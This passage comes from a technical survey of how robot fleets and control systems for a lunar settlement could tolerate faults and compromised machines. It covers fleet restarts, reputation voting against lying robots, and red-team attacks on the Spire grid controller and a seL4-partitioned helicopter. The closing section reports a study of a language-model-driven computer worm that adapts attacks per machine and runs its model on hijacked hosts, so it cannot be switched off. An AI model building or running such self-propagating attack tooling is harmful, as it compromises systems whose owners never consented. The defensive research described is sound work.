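Three trials per method show that the idea can work, but are too few to show how often it will. Aina and colleagues also report that pushing fails in dead ends and that the method works poorly with too many robots. On a hard floor, lunar gravity should make little difference, since it reduces the pusher's grip and the dead robot's friction about equally. Weight matters more, because a few small robots are unlikely to move a 900 kg rover out of the hatch between zones 1 and 2. The base would therefore need at least one strong robot on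 each side of the hatch. Wheels that turn freely without power would also help, though a rover with such wheels would need a brake when it stops on a slope.

The pushing robots rely on touch, so a compromised robot can't stop them by reporting that it is healthy. But it can push back if its motors still have power. It can also use the same behavior to push a healthy robot into a hatchway.

### Restarting one robot out of 96

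*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger test with real machines. Ninety-six two-armed robots packed phones into boxes from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour off for lunch, while a shared control program learned from their attempts. There were 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen faults began with a computing or network problem, nine began with a hardware problem, and in the other two the robot wasn't ready to work.

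At 11:24, for example, robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor in its base. The system restarted it, which took 11 minutes, and the robot was back at work by 11:37. The rest of the fleet kept working in the meantime. Over the whole day, the fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours to faults, or 1.3 percent. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, the fleet completed 99 percent as many attempts as in the ten minutes before, and the lowest figure was 88 percent.

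Each robot has a permanent place in the fleet, and each run of its control software gets a new identity. When the software stops responding, the system ends that run, even if it may only be slow, and starts a fresh copy in the same place. The fresh copy discards any command computed for the old one, because a late command could move the robot's arms based on a scene that has since changed.

The researchers also used the day's records to estimate what would have happened if every fault had stopped the whole fleet. With a five-minute stop for each fault, the fleet would have completed 86 percent as many attempts as it did, and with a ten-minute stop, 74 percent. Larger fleets would lose more, because faults happen more often and each one stops more robots. If every robot had to wait for the slowest one before the control program could learn anything new, the fleet would have completed 33 percent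 as many attempts. A settlement should therefore avoid schedules in which all robots must finish one step before any can begin the next.

The robots weren't completely separate. In a common-cause failure at 17:17, a computer ran out of memory and stopped robots 44 to 47 within two minutes of one another, and none of the four returned before the run ended. All 96 robots got their movements from six cloud servers over a single network link. They also ran one control program, which learned from the whole fleet's experience, so false data from one robot might affect the behavior of the rest. Nobody tested this, since the run had faults but no attackers. People were on hand to fix hardware and judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

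### Faults that come and go

The robots in that run mostly failed in obvious ways. A fault that appears for a second and then vanishes is harder to catch, and it looks much like the work of an intruder who falsifies only some messages. Oğuz and colleagues simulated such faults in robots that follow a leader in formation, where most robots take their position from two others ahead of them. Each robot also sets up a backup route to the leader through different neighbors. It compares the positions it receives over the two routes and switches to the backup when the difference is too large to be noise.

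In a test, 200 simulated robots each had a 10 percent chance of a fault every second. Nearly all of them kept their places in the formation when they had backup routes, but without those routes the formation broke up within 25 seconds. When the researchers raised the chance of a fault to 35 percent for 20 seconds, about half of the robots drifted too far out of place to recover, because undetected errors accumulated.

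Detection was worst when faults were rare. With one faulty source, the method caught about 22 percent of faults when they were very infrequent and about 90 percent when they affected half of the data. An intruder who falsifies one reading in a hundred would be hard to catch. Such rare false readings do little damage in a formation, but in a settlement a single one can be enough to open a breaker. The method also relies on the leader always being sound, which no robot in a settlement is guaranteed to be.

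### Staking reputation on a report

In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had real robots vote on what they had seen, with a penalty for being wrong. Twelve small robots drove around an arena with a red, a green and a blue landmark. A tag on each landmark, readable only from about 10 cm away, showed whether it was valuable. The robots had to agree on the exact color of the valuable landmark, which was red, although their cheap cameras all registered colors slightly differently.

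The robots kept their reports in a blockchain, a log that every participant stores and in which each new block of entries is tied to the one before, so nobody can quietly rewrite it. Each robot also owned reputation tokens. A vote worked like this:

1. A robot drove up to a landmark, measured its color and read the tag. It then sent a report with its identity, its measurement and a vote on whether the landmark was valuable. With the report, it deposited a fixed share of its tokens, usually a third.
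2. A program that ran identically on every robot grouped reports of similar colors into one proposal. If each deposit was a third of a robot's tokens, at most three proposals could be open at once.
3. The program counted the votes on a proposal once the deposits reached two thirds of what all the robots together could deposit on it. Votes counted in proportion to the deposits, and the majority won.
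4. Robots on the winning side got their deposits back and divided the losers' deposits among themselves. They also shared a batch of new tokens.

Suppose that each of the twelve robots starts with 30 tokens and deposits 10. Deposits could total 120, so the program counts the votes when they reach 80, after eight reports. Three of the eight reports come from liars, so the five honest robots win. Under the experiment's rules, the winners share 120 new tokens and the 30 that the liars deposited, so each winner gains 30.

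| Robots | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest robots that voted | 150 | 300 | 41.7% | 62.5% |
| Three liars | 90 | 60 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Four honest robots that arrived too late | 120 | 120 | 33.3% | 25% |

The liars lose half their influence in a single vote. The new tokens also reduce the influence of robots that don't vote, so an attacker can't keep its influence by staying silent. But this penalizes slow honest robots too, including any that were busy with something more urgent.

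The two-thirds threshold balances the risks of two kinds of attack. If the program waited for more deposits, robots holding less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by not voting. If it waited for fewer, the same robots could make up a majority of the votes it counted.

### Twelve robots, four attackers

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with real robots, 160 of them with one to four attackers. The attackers lied about which landmark was valuable, refused to vote, did both, or physically got in the way. The group never reached a wrong agreement. With up to three attackers, its estimate of the color was as accurate as with none, while a plain average of all reports was often far off. Decisions took less than 50 percent longer with one or two attackers, but much longer with three or four.

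The 3*f* + 1 rule allows at most three attackers among twelve machines. Four attackers hold exactly a third of the tokens, so a single mistake by an honest robot can change the result of a vote. Only 40 of the real trials had four attackers. All 40 succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

Each of the 400 longer, simulated trials had four attackers, and the group reached a wrong agreement in five of them. In those five, the attackers ended up with more than 60 percent of the tokens, because the reputation rule rewarded them for winning and made their next win easier. In the other trials, the rule worked as intended. After about five agreements, most of the faulty robots had little reputation left, and the average time to agree had fallen from 6 minutes to 3.7.

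A settlement could use such a vote for facts that change slowly, such as whether a patched wall is holding, but the vote would be too slow for a serious leak. In the HabSim run with the 7 cm hole, cabin pressure would have fallen below the crew's limit in a little over three minutes, before twelve robots in a small arena had typically finished their first vote. The robots also have to visit the place, and sending two thirds of a base's robots to inspect one wall would leave few for other work.

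Reputation can also mislead. Pacheco and colleagues point out that a robot could wait for others to report, copy the most trusted robots and gain tokens without observing anything itself. They suggest keeping votes encrypted until the deposits are complete. That would stop the copying, but not an intruder that reports honestly for months, builds up a large share of the tokens and then uses them to back one important lie.

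### A blockade that voting could not prevent

In some trials, the attackers tried to keep the other robots from seeing the red landmark. They parked in front of it and switched on blue lights to spoil the camera readings. Three or four attackers together formed a wall that the others had trouble getting past. The robots took about as long to agree as they did when attackers both lied and refused to vote. The blockers lost reputation more slowly than robots that only lied or only refused to vote.

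The vote could not prevent this, and Pacheco and colleagues call protection against physical attacks an open problem. They suggest that the robots could report such attacks, agree on who is responsible and expel the attackers from the voting. Expulsion would not physically remove the attackers, so three of them in front of a hatch would still block it.

A settlement would need to combine the vote with physical action against the robot, such as having the controllers cut its power and a stronger robot then push it. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. Wall cameras would also help, because it is harder for a robot to block every view of a landmark or valve than to block the path to it.

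### Lies just inside the limit

Swarm Oracle's group kept the same twelve members, whereas a settlement's fleet would change as landers brought new robots. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) studied groups that robots can join and leave. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose rules run as a program on a blockchain. Their robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white. The true figure was 25 percent, but the white tiles were clustered, so even honest robots reported quite different numbers.

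An earlier defense accepted only estimates within 10 percentage points of the group's average and gave no reward for the rest. The rule was public, so an attacker could work around it. Zakir and colleagues programmed lying robots to report about 9 points below the average, with a little random noise so the reports wouldn't be identical. The filter accepted these reports, the average fell, and the lying robots then reported 9 points below the new average.

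A simple calculation shows how this can make the filter reject honest reports. If all honest robots report 25 percent and half of the group lies in this way, the average settles at 16 percent. If slightly more than half lie, the average falls below 15 percent, which is more than 10 points from the honest reports, so the filter starts to reject them. In a related test, half of the initial robots always reported zero, and adding honest robots later could not correct the estimate.

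The new system replaces the fixed filter with a vote on membership. About every eight minutes, each robot checks the others' recent estimates. If three or more are nearly identical, it suspects the robots that sent them, since the match may be a sign of collusion. Otherwise, it suspects robots whose estimates are unusually far from the average. A vote starts when at least half of the robots with voting rights, and no fewer than five, ask for one. Each voter then submits a list of suspects, and a robot leaves the group if it appears on at least half of the lists and on no fewer than five. The liars use the same procedure to vote against honest robots.

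New robots have to serve a probation before they can vote. The researchers compared a one-estimate probation with a ten-estimate probation in three experiments that each began with twelve simulated robots. The longer probation made the estimates more accurate throughout. The difference was greatest when the group began healthy and every newcomer was a liar. In that experiment, the liars' share of the group reached 100 percent with the one-estimate probation. With the ten-estimate probation, it peaked at 80 percent, but most of the liars couldn't vote yet, and their share was below a third by the end.

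The researchers added no liars during the last 15 minutes of each one-hour run, so the recovery looks somewhat better than it would have in a continuing attack. Tests with real robots, starting with eight on a one-square-meter floor, went similarly, but the researchers did only one run for each of the four combinations of liar and probation period.

The groups also expelled honest robots. In all three experiments, this happened less often with the longer probation. Even with the longer probation, it was more common when the group kept growing than when newcomers only replaced expelled robots. It was also more common with subtle liars than with crude ones. The test for collusion contributed to the problem because, as honest robots converged on the right answer, it could mistake their similar estimates for collusion.

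A rule that punishes close agreement would be a serious flaw in a settlement, because four sound gauges in the same room ought to show nearly the same pressure, and the rule would expel them first. Losing honest robots can also disable the voting system. In the simulations, only the original robots could add blocks to the log, so when the liars expelled too many of them, the log could stall, which would prevent any further expulsions.

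Probation is still useful for robots that have just landed or returned from quarantine. It doesn't protect against a robot that an intruder takes over after years of good service, because that robot already has a vote.

### Judging the rover instead of the measurement

A compromised rover may also lie about where it has been, for example by claiming it was in zone 1 when somebody opened a breaker cabinet in zone 2. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (Holden, Dayoub and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for rovers from different companies or countries working near each other on the Moon. Operators may declare safety zones that others should keep out of, and nobody can watch every rover all the time.

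Each rover reports its own path and occasional sightings of other rovers. A lying rover invents a path and adjusts its sightings to fit. Suppose rover C enters a safety zone and claims to have gone around it. Rovers A and B each see C once where it really is, but C supplies four measurements that agree with its false path.

Ordinary software for reconstructing paths is designed for errors that are scattered and don't agree with one another, as when a camera mistakes one rock for another. It picks the paths that fit the most data and discards the rest as outliers. Accepting C's data means discarding two measurements, while accepting A's and B's means discarding four, so the software discards the two true sightings. C can make its version harder to reject by sending more false data. W-MSR has a related weakness because it also filters values by how well they fit the others.

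Holden and colleagues judge whole rovers instead. Their method considers every possible group of trustworthy rovers and asks two things about it. Sightings between members of the group should fit the paths the members claim. Sightings between members and outsiders should *not* fit, because some of the outsiders are lying. For both sets of sightings, the method calculates *p*, the probability of errors at least this large if every rover were honest. The group's score is

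*q* = log *p*(inside the group) − log *p*(between the group and outsiders)

In an invented example, the group of A and B might have *p* = 0.5 inside and 0.001 across its boundary, for a score of 6.2. The group of A and C contains a contradiction, so it might have *p* = 0.01 inside and 0.02 across its boundary, for a score of −0.7. The method picks A and B, discards everything C reported and reconstructs C's path from what A and B saw. It fills the gaps between sightings by assuming only that a rover can't jump from one place to another.

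In simulations with five rovers, one of them lying, this method rejected 90.8 percent of the false measurements when rovers could see both the direction and the distance of others. Two standard methods rejected 7.1 and 6.4 percent. In the hardest case, two lying rovers backed each other up and rovers could see only the direction of others. The new method rejected 64.6 percent of the false measurements, against about 5 percent for the standard methods, but a little over a quarter of the measurements it rejected were honest.

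The method worked well in poor visibility. When 80 percent of the possible sightings were missing, it still rejected about 81 percent of the false measurements if the remaining sightings included distance. Holden and colleagues also tested it on the recorded paths of three real rovers in Moon-like terrain. They invented a lie for one rover and simulated the sightings. The method identified the lying rover and showed that it had entered the forbidden area.

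The method assumes that at least one rover is untrustworthy and that no more than half are. If every rover is honest, it may still accuse one, since chance alone will make some group score best. The second assumption is needed because two cooperating liars are just as consistent with each other as honest rovers are. In the invented base, a flaw in make A could compromise five of the ten robots in every zone. If those five gave false reports that agreed with each other, the honest group and the lying group would score about the same, and the method couldn't tell which was which.

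Fleet size also limits the check. Five rovers form 32 possible groups, ten form 1,024 and thirty form more than a billion, so a base would do better to run the check separately in each zone. Because the results arrive after the event, they would help the crew decide which robot to take apart but wouldn't stop it from reaching the cabinet. Fixed cameras with separate power and software would make the evidence much stronger, because they don't belong to any rover.

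### Small arenas and scripted attackers

In all of these experiments with lying robots, the researchers decided how many would lie, a choice an intruder would make in a real attack. Swarm Oracle's twelve robots were the same model and ran the same software, so one flaw could have compromised all twelve. The trials show what happens when up to a third of the robots lie, but they don't show that an intruder would stop at a third.

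The attackers also followed fixed scripts. In Swarm Oracle, all the attackers in a trial behaved the same way from beginning to end. None of them waited for an honest robot to make a mistake, stole another robot's identity, or tampered with the log. The liars that stayed 9 points below the average were a partial exception, because Zakir and colleagues designed them to beat one particular filter. Their success makes it harder to trust defenses that have been tested only against general-purpose liars.

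Zakir and colleagues argue that their new system is harder to beat because each robot can keep its method of spotting liars secret. But in their experiments, every robot used the same method, so an intruder inside one robot could read it and work out which lies would pass.

Conditions in the Swarm Oracle trials were also easier than they would be in a settlement. When a robot broke down permanently, the researchers stopped the trial and repaired it, so permanent breakdowns never accumulated on top of the attacks. In a settlement they might, because a robot could wait months for a part. The robots also voted on colors and floor tiles, which stayed the same during the vote. Air pressure in a leaking room keeps changing, so an honest report from two minutes ago can look like a lie.

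Letting a determined person use a compromised machine is the simplest way to find out what they would do with it. Engineers have done this with control systems for power grids.

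## Attack experiments on replicated and partitioned control systems

In 2017, a security testing team from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, attacked Spire, an experimental control system for power grids. Around the same time, another professional team tried to take over an unmanned helicopter whose software had new internal barriers. In both trials, the organizers eventually put the attackers inside the system, and they still couldn't reach the critical equipment. These trials come closer than any simulation to the case of a compromised robot inside a base, although the attackers couldn't move around or physically handle equipment as a robot could.

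### How Spire is built

A power company monitors and operates its distant breakers through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. One server, the master, collects readings and sends out commands. It usually has a backup that takes over if it stops. The backup protects against crashes, but not against an intruder who takes control of the master and, through it, the breakers.

Spire replaces the master with replicas that must agree on each order. Four replicas can withstand one intrusion, and six can do so while one is being restored. Each replica runs its own build of the program, randomly rearranged by the compiler, and gets a new build at every proactive recovery.

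The replicas vote over their own network, which is physically separate from the one that leads to the operators' screens and the breakers. An attacker on that second network therefore can't disrupt the voting without first taking over a replica. The small computers that operate the breakers also need protection, because they typically use old, insecure protocols. Spire puts a proxy computer in front of each and connects the two with a single cable, so the insecure protocol runs only on that cable.

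A replicated database can lose its contents for good if too many replicas crash at once. After such a crash in Spire, according to Babay and colleagues, new replicas can read from the equipment which breakers are open. A base could restart its controllers in the same way after a power failure. They would recover the present state of the valves and breakers, but not the record of who had moved them or when.

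### Three days against Spire

For the 2017 exercise, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a model of a power company's network with two control systems. One was a commercial product, set up according to the US government's recommended practices. The other was Spire with four replicas. Spire controlled seven simulated breakers through a real equipment controller, plus ten simulated controllers. A program opened and closed the breakers in a fixed cycle, and the attackers' task was to disrupt that cycle. Spire's developers could watch but not intervene.

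The Sandia team began in the company's office network, behind a firewall meant to protect the breakers. Within a few hours, the team reached the commercial system, replaced the settings of its equipment controller and took control of it. When the organizers moved the team onto the operations network, the team also blocked updates to the operator's screen and sent altered ones.

From the same starting point, the team made no progress against Spire. After a couple of hours, it reported that it couldn't see any of the system and asked for access to Spire's operations network. Two days of attempts to impersonate machines and flood the network also failed.

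On the third day, the organizers gave the team an ordinary user account on one of the four replicas, along with Spire's source code. The attackers shut down that replica's communications, which had no effect because the other three kept working. They then replaced its communication program with a modified version that exploited a flaw they had found, but it lacked the latest encryption and couldn't communicate with the other replicas. The other replicas accepted a second modified version, but the flaw it exploited was in a part of the program that Spire's settings turn off. Finally, the team got full control of the machine and the newest source code but still couldn't disrupt the breakers.

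SERDP-ESTCP, the US defense department's environmental research program that funded the trials, reports that the replicas ignored illegal commands to the protected equipment. A separate monitor, trained for 24 hours on normal traffic, detected every attack.

Babay and colleagues attribute Spire's resistance to attack in the first two days largely to encryption and basic network settings, more than to voting. They had fixed in advance which address and network switch port each machine could use. Each machine's firewall blocked all traffic except the few connections Spire needs, and the operating system was a recent version with little else installed. They think that without the network settings, the attackers could probably have stopped the system from working without compromising a replica.

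The replicas' ability to outvote an intruder mattered only on the third day, and only within its design limit. The attackers were never given a second replica, and a system built for *f* = 1 has no guarantees once two are compromised. Proactive recovery wasn't running either, since it requires six replicas. The attackers also worked from another site, and Babay and colleagues suspect that closer contact would have led to a wider range of attacks. They don't claim that Spire would have survived a longer attempt.

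It is good news for a settlement that network settings get the credit, because they add no launch mass. They suit breaker cabinets that never move. But a robot that roams between zones by radio isn't plugged into a fixed socket, so it has to prove its identity with cryptographic keys, which an intruder who has compromised the robot can use.

### Six days in a power plant

In January 2018 the developers installed Spire in a disused steam plant in Hawaii whose control systems were still connected to the grid. This version had six replicas, enough to withstand an intrusion while a replica was recovering. It managed three real breakers and sixteen simulated controllers for six days without interruption and without harming the plant's other systems. In some areas it responded about twice as fast as the plant's own system, according to SERDP-ESTCP.

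The plant trial tested the six-replica design without intruders, and the Sandia exercise included intruders but not automatic recovery. Neither tested automatic recovery during an attack, which a settlement would depend on for years.

Distance between replicas seems manageable. In *Network-Attack-Resilient Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Tantillo and colleagues, 2018), a replicated control system spread over 250 miles delivered nearly 99.999 percent of its updates within 100 milliseconds during a 30-hour run. The zones of a base would be much closer together. A replica on Earth, however, would vote on a command to a lunar breaker seconds after the other replicas had decided.

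One drawback of a fixed recovery schedule is that it restores healthy machines while a compromised one waits its turn. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes TOLERANCE, a system that uses feedback to decide when to restore a replica. A base could use similar feedback to restore a machine ahead of schedule, but it should also keep the schedule because a careful intruder may leave no signs to detect.

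### Four relays instead of six

Some equipment must respond in less than 100 milliseconds. A protective relay watches the current on a power line and opens a breaker when it detects a short circuit or an overload. The American standard allows it a quarter of a cycle of the alternating current, or 4.167 milliseconds. Utilities often install several relays for the same job, each able to open the breaker alone, so one compromised relay can cause an outage.

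In *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues found a way to meet this deadline with fewer machines than a control center needs. The replicas in a control center have to agree on the order of all commands, but a breaker needs only the latest one. Each relay can therefore choose a command independently from the shared measurements, and the breaker moves when *f* + 1 relays issue the same command at about the same time. If at most *f* relays are compromised, at least one of those must be sound.

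This takes 2*f* + *k* + 1 relays instead of 3*f* + 2*k* + 1. With one relay compromised and one recovering, the total is four instead of six. That leaves two sound relays, exactly the *f* + 1 that the breaker requires.

Each command carries the time and expires after a millisecond, to keep an intruder from resending old commands. In the version that requires the least work from the breaker, the relays also combine their approvals into one signature, which *f* + 1 of them must help produce. They must all sign an identical message, but their clocks may differ by up to a millisecond. Each relay therefore signs twice, once for the current millisecond and once for the next. If one clock reads 41 and another 42, the first relay signs for 41 and 42 and the second for 42 and 43, so their signatures for 42 can be combined.

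Bommareddy and colleagues can use fewer controllers because they assume that an attacker has no physical access to the equipment and can't falsify the measurements that all the relays share. A robot that can open the cabinet may violate both assumptions. The base could use fewer controllers for breakers behind a wall or lock that no robot can get through, and keep the larger number for the rest. The device that checks commands at the breaker is still a single point of failure, so it should do as little as possible.

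Johns Hopkins University's *Spire* reports that this version withstood another Sandia attack in 2022. The test included relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy, according to the university's *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems*. In *ByzSec*, Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues (2024) later tested a related design against the timing requirements of a 345-kilovolt system. Using three manufacturers provides some diversity, but two of four relays would have to be the same make, and one flaw could then compromise both.

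A compromised machine may also send correct messages too late. *GeoShield* (2025) describes a system that scores each machine on its timing. In a test with two virtual substations, a compromised machine delayed three messages by a second each, and its score fell so low that it had to stop delaying messages or be flagged. After that, it could delay only one message in 66 without being flagged.

### When an accident comes before the attack

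An intruder in a settlement may wait until a leak or a fire has disabled part of the base. In *Tolerating Compound Threats in Critical Infrastructure Control Systems*, Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues studied the equivalent on Earth, a hurricane followed by a cyberattack on a power company in Hawaii or Florida. They concluded that no existing control system copes adequately with the combination.

The strongest design examined has eighteen replicas, six at each of three sites. It needs ten working replicas to withstand one intrusion. If a storm floods one site, the remaining twelve can carry on. If an attacker then cuts the connections to a second site, the six healthy replicas left cannot collect the required ten votes.

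The same thing could happen to the base with four breaker controllers in each of its three zones, where a decision needs seven votes. If a leak closes zone 1 and an intruder cuts off zone 2, the four controllers in zone 3 can't make a decision for the base. Four controllers are enough for a separate system with *f* = 1, so they could still work if someone reconfigured them to count only themselves as members.

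Bommareddy and colleagues added such a command to Spire. It has to come from outside the voting because the surviving replicas can't approve anything by vote. The command restored the system in cases that would otherwise have led to a long outage, though the researchers say there is still no complete solution. Spire's latest version, 2.1, released in February 2024, includes the feature.

Anyone who can issue that command can also abuse it. An intruder might use it to declare two compromised controllers to be the whole system. In a settlement, the command should probably require a physical key in each zone that the crew can turn and the robots can't. An uncrewed base would have to get the command from Earth, which would give attackers a reason to steal the key held there.

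### Attackers in a helicopter's camera

Replicas protect decisions that several computers share, but most of a robot's own functions run on one or two computers, where one supplier's camera software may run alongside the steering software. The defense there is to isolate the software components from each other within the computer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded an unusually demanding test of this isolation through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program.

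The largest test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. One computer flies the aircraft, and a second, the mission computer, communicates with the ground station, handles the camera and sends the first computer directions on where to go. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that professional attackers needed less than an hour to break into the original version. They could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

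The original mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines, so a flaw in any part of it exposed the rest. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They moved the whole program, with its Linux operating system, onto a small kernel called seL4. (A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware.) This alone added no security.
2. They split the program into partitions, with only the necessary connections between them.
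3. They rewrote the most critical parts in a language that rules out many common memory errors. The camera software stayed as it was, in its own partition with its own copy of Linux.

The attackers then had six weeks and access to all the code and documents, but failed to break in. Next, the organizers gave them full control of the camera partition, but they never reached the other partition. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that this other partition held the code for talking to the flight computer and the ground station.

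In February 2017 the team repeated the test in the air, with people on board. One attack came from an infected maintenance device in a USB socket. Another started in the camera software and was meant to change the helicopter's route. Neither affected the flight, and DARPA's *HACMS* says that the pilots noticed no difference. In their final report, the attackers said they had found no break in the isolation provided by the verified components.

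An intruder in the camera partition could still send false data to the mission software, which checked that data before using it. A settlement robot would be more vulnerable to false camera data because it steers by its cameras. If its vision software wrongly reports an empty floor, the robot could hit someone standing there even if its partitions are perfectly isolated. The partition that controls the motors needs a sensor of its own, such as a bumper switch, and a speed limit that the vision software can't change.

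The helicopter's engineers also deliberately excluded some attacks. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorized user may order anything, including a crash, and they can't prevent an attacker from jamming the radio. In a settlement, many problems would start with an authorized user or robot. A robot with permission to turn a valve can turn it at the wrong moment, and no partition inside the robot will reject an order it is allowed to give, so the order has to be blocked by voting at the valve.

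### What the seL4 proof covers

The isolation held in these tests, but attackers can try only a limited number of attacks. The main argument for seL4 is a mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line.

seL4 controls access through *capabilities*, which are tokens that combine a reference to one object, such as a block of memory, with a list of what the holder may do to it. A program without the right token can't touch the object. The proof shows that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires. For a suitably configured system, three further results follow:

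- No program ever gains more authority than the system's access policy gives it.
- No program can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change.
- No program can read data without permission, at least through the channels that the proof models.

If the policy lets the camera software do nothing except send messages to the mission software, the camera software can affect only itself and the part of the mission software that receives those messages, whatever code an intruder runs in it. On some processors the proof extends to the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

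seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof leaves out. It takes for granted about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that no device misbehaves while writing directly to memory. Many cameras and network cards write to memory this way, so their drivers need checking as well. Information can still leak through timing, when one program measures how long another takes. Such a leak can't move a valve, but it might reveal the key that authorizes somebody to do so.

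The proof's largest assumption is that the hardware works as described. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection from Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that were missing from everyone's models of the hardware. seL4's developers add that the proof no longer applies if a cosmic ray changes the memory. This is rare on the ground but a routine concern in space, so a proven kernel on the Moon would still need error-correcting memory and a second computer to compare results with.

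*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which describes the work from the kernel developers' side, says that the seL4 kernel is formally verified but that the argument from the kernel to the security of the whole helicopter remained partly informal. DARPA makes the stronger claim that mathematics guaranteed the attackers would stay in their partition. The paper is the better guide for a settlement, where most mistakes would probably be in the access policy. If the policy lets a robot's vision software write to its motor controller, seL4 will allow it.

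The proofs now also cover the security of isolation on 64-bit Arm processors, which are newer than those in the original work. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs about concurrent execution and timing leaks as work in progress. Collins Aerospace (2025) has begun putting seL4 into mission software for other aircraft.

The main objection to such proofs used to be the labor involved, since verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. In the summary of a September talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), David Hardin of Collins Aerospace wrote that AI agents are rapidly lowering the barriers to using the tools for such proofs. But a proof that takes less work may cover much less than seL4's. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't establish that the program gives the right answer.

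Proofs that took less work would help most where a small program protects something important, such as the vote counter at a breaker or the code that checks messages from the camera. A designer could then prove those programs even if the rest of the robot remained unproven.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers can use proof to try to remove the flaws from one program, or they can accept that every program has flaws and use diverse programs to try to keep those flaws from coinciding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested how well diversity works when people write the programs separately.

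Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with a reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 130 if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

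The average program failed about 700 times in a million. If a designer picked three programs at random and let the majority decide, at least two would fail together about 37 times in a million, compared with roughly once if their failures were independent. Voting would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

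Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before why separate teams fail together. Some cases are simply harder than others. Let *d* be the probability that a newly written program fails in a given case. A single program's overall failure rate is the average of *d*, and the rate at which two programs fail together is

average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if all cases are equally hard. Suppose 99 percent of cases never cause trouble, and the other 1 percent cause one program in ten to fail. On average, a program then fails in 0.1 percent of all cases. Two programs written by teams that never communicated both fail in 0.01 percent of cases, a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

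The experiment drew strong criticism, especially from Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the method of writing several versions, and his colleagues. They objected that the programmers were students, the acceptance tests were too weak and the work lacked controls that their own method requires. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that diversity was useless. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that teams using deliberately different methods could share fewer failures than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, because each team then finds different cases hard. Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions may still be more reliable than one written with great care.

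The critics may well be right that professional programs would share fewer failures. But Knight and Leveson's point was that designers can't multiply failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, and none of the objections refutes that. For the base with two makes of robot, the hard cases would include a sensor half covered in dust or a hatch that is neither open nor shut. Both makers may get those wrong, and both will certainly repeat any error in a specification they share.

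Spire's randomized builds are much less diverse than the 27 programs because they all come from the same source code and share its errors. However, they take almost no extra work to produce, whereas writing 27 separate programs requires 27 teams.

### When AI looks for the flaws

Diversity is supposed to slow an attacker down because each variant takes a separate effort to break, but that effort is decreasing. Callahan reports that in June 2026, researchers at the security company Qualys had an AI model search the Linux kernel, and it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for nine years. The standard protective measures didn't stop an attack on the flaw, and the only remedy was to install a corrected kernel and restart.

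Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether variety stops an attack that adapts. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attack methods, so correcting a few flaws could halt them. This one used a language model to examine each machine and work out how to attack it. The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, and the design lets the worm run it on machines it has taken over, so the worm doesn't depend on an AI company's service that somebody could switch off.

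The researchers released it in a sealed test network of 33 machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In 15 runs of a week each, it took control of an average of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but different copies kept trying until one got through. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws had become public after the model's training ended, by using published information about them.

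The conditions favored the worm, because every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and no defensive software was running. Spire's network was nearly the opposite. The results show that a mixture of systems alone won't stop such a worm, but they don't show that the worm would get past Spire's settings or seL4's partitions. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access.

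Proactive recovery depends on restoring controllers faster than an intruder can compromise them. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly one new machine every seven or eight hours. In the invented base, each of the six breaker controllers is restored every six hours, and an intruder has to hold two at once. That schedule might be just fast enough against a worm at that pace, but I wouldn't count on it. Several copies of the worm can work at the same time, and its pace depended on a small model that made hundreds of slow calls per target. A better model on faster chips would need less time.

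Restoring a controller also does less against this kind of attack. The worm exploited default passwords, exposed interfaces and careless handling of input as well as flaws in particular programs. Rearranging a program's memory changes none of those. If a clean copy has the same weak password, the worm can take it over the same way it took over the last one, so each recovery would also have to issue new passwords and keys. The recovery schedule does give the crew a regular chance to install fixes on one controller at a time without stopping the service.

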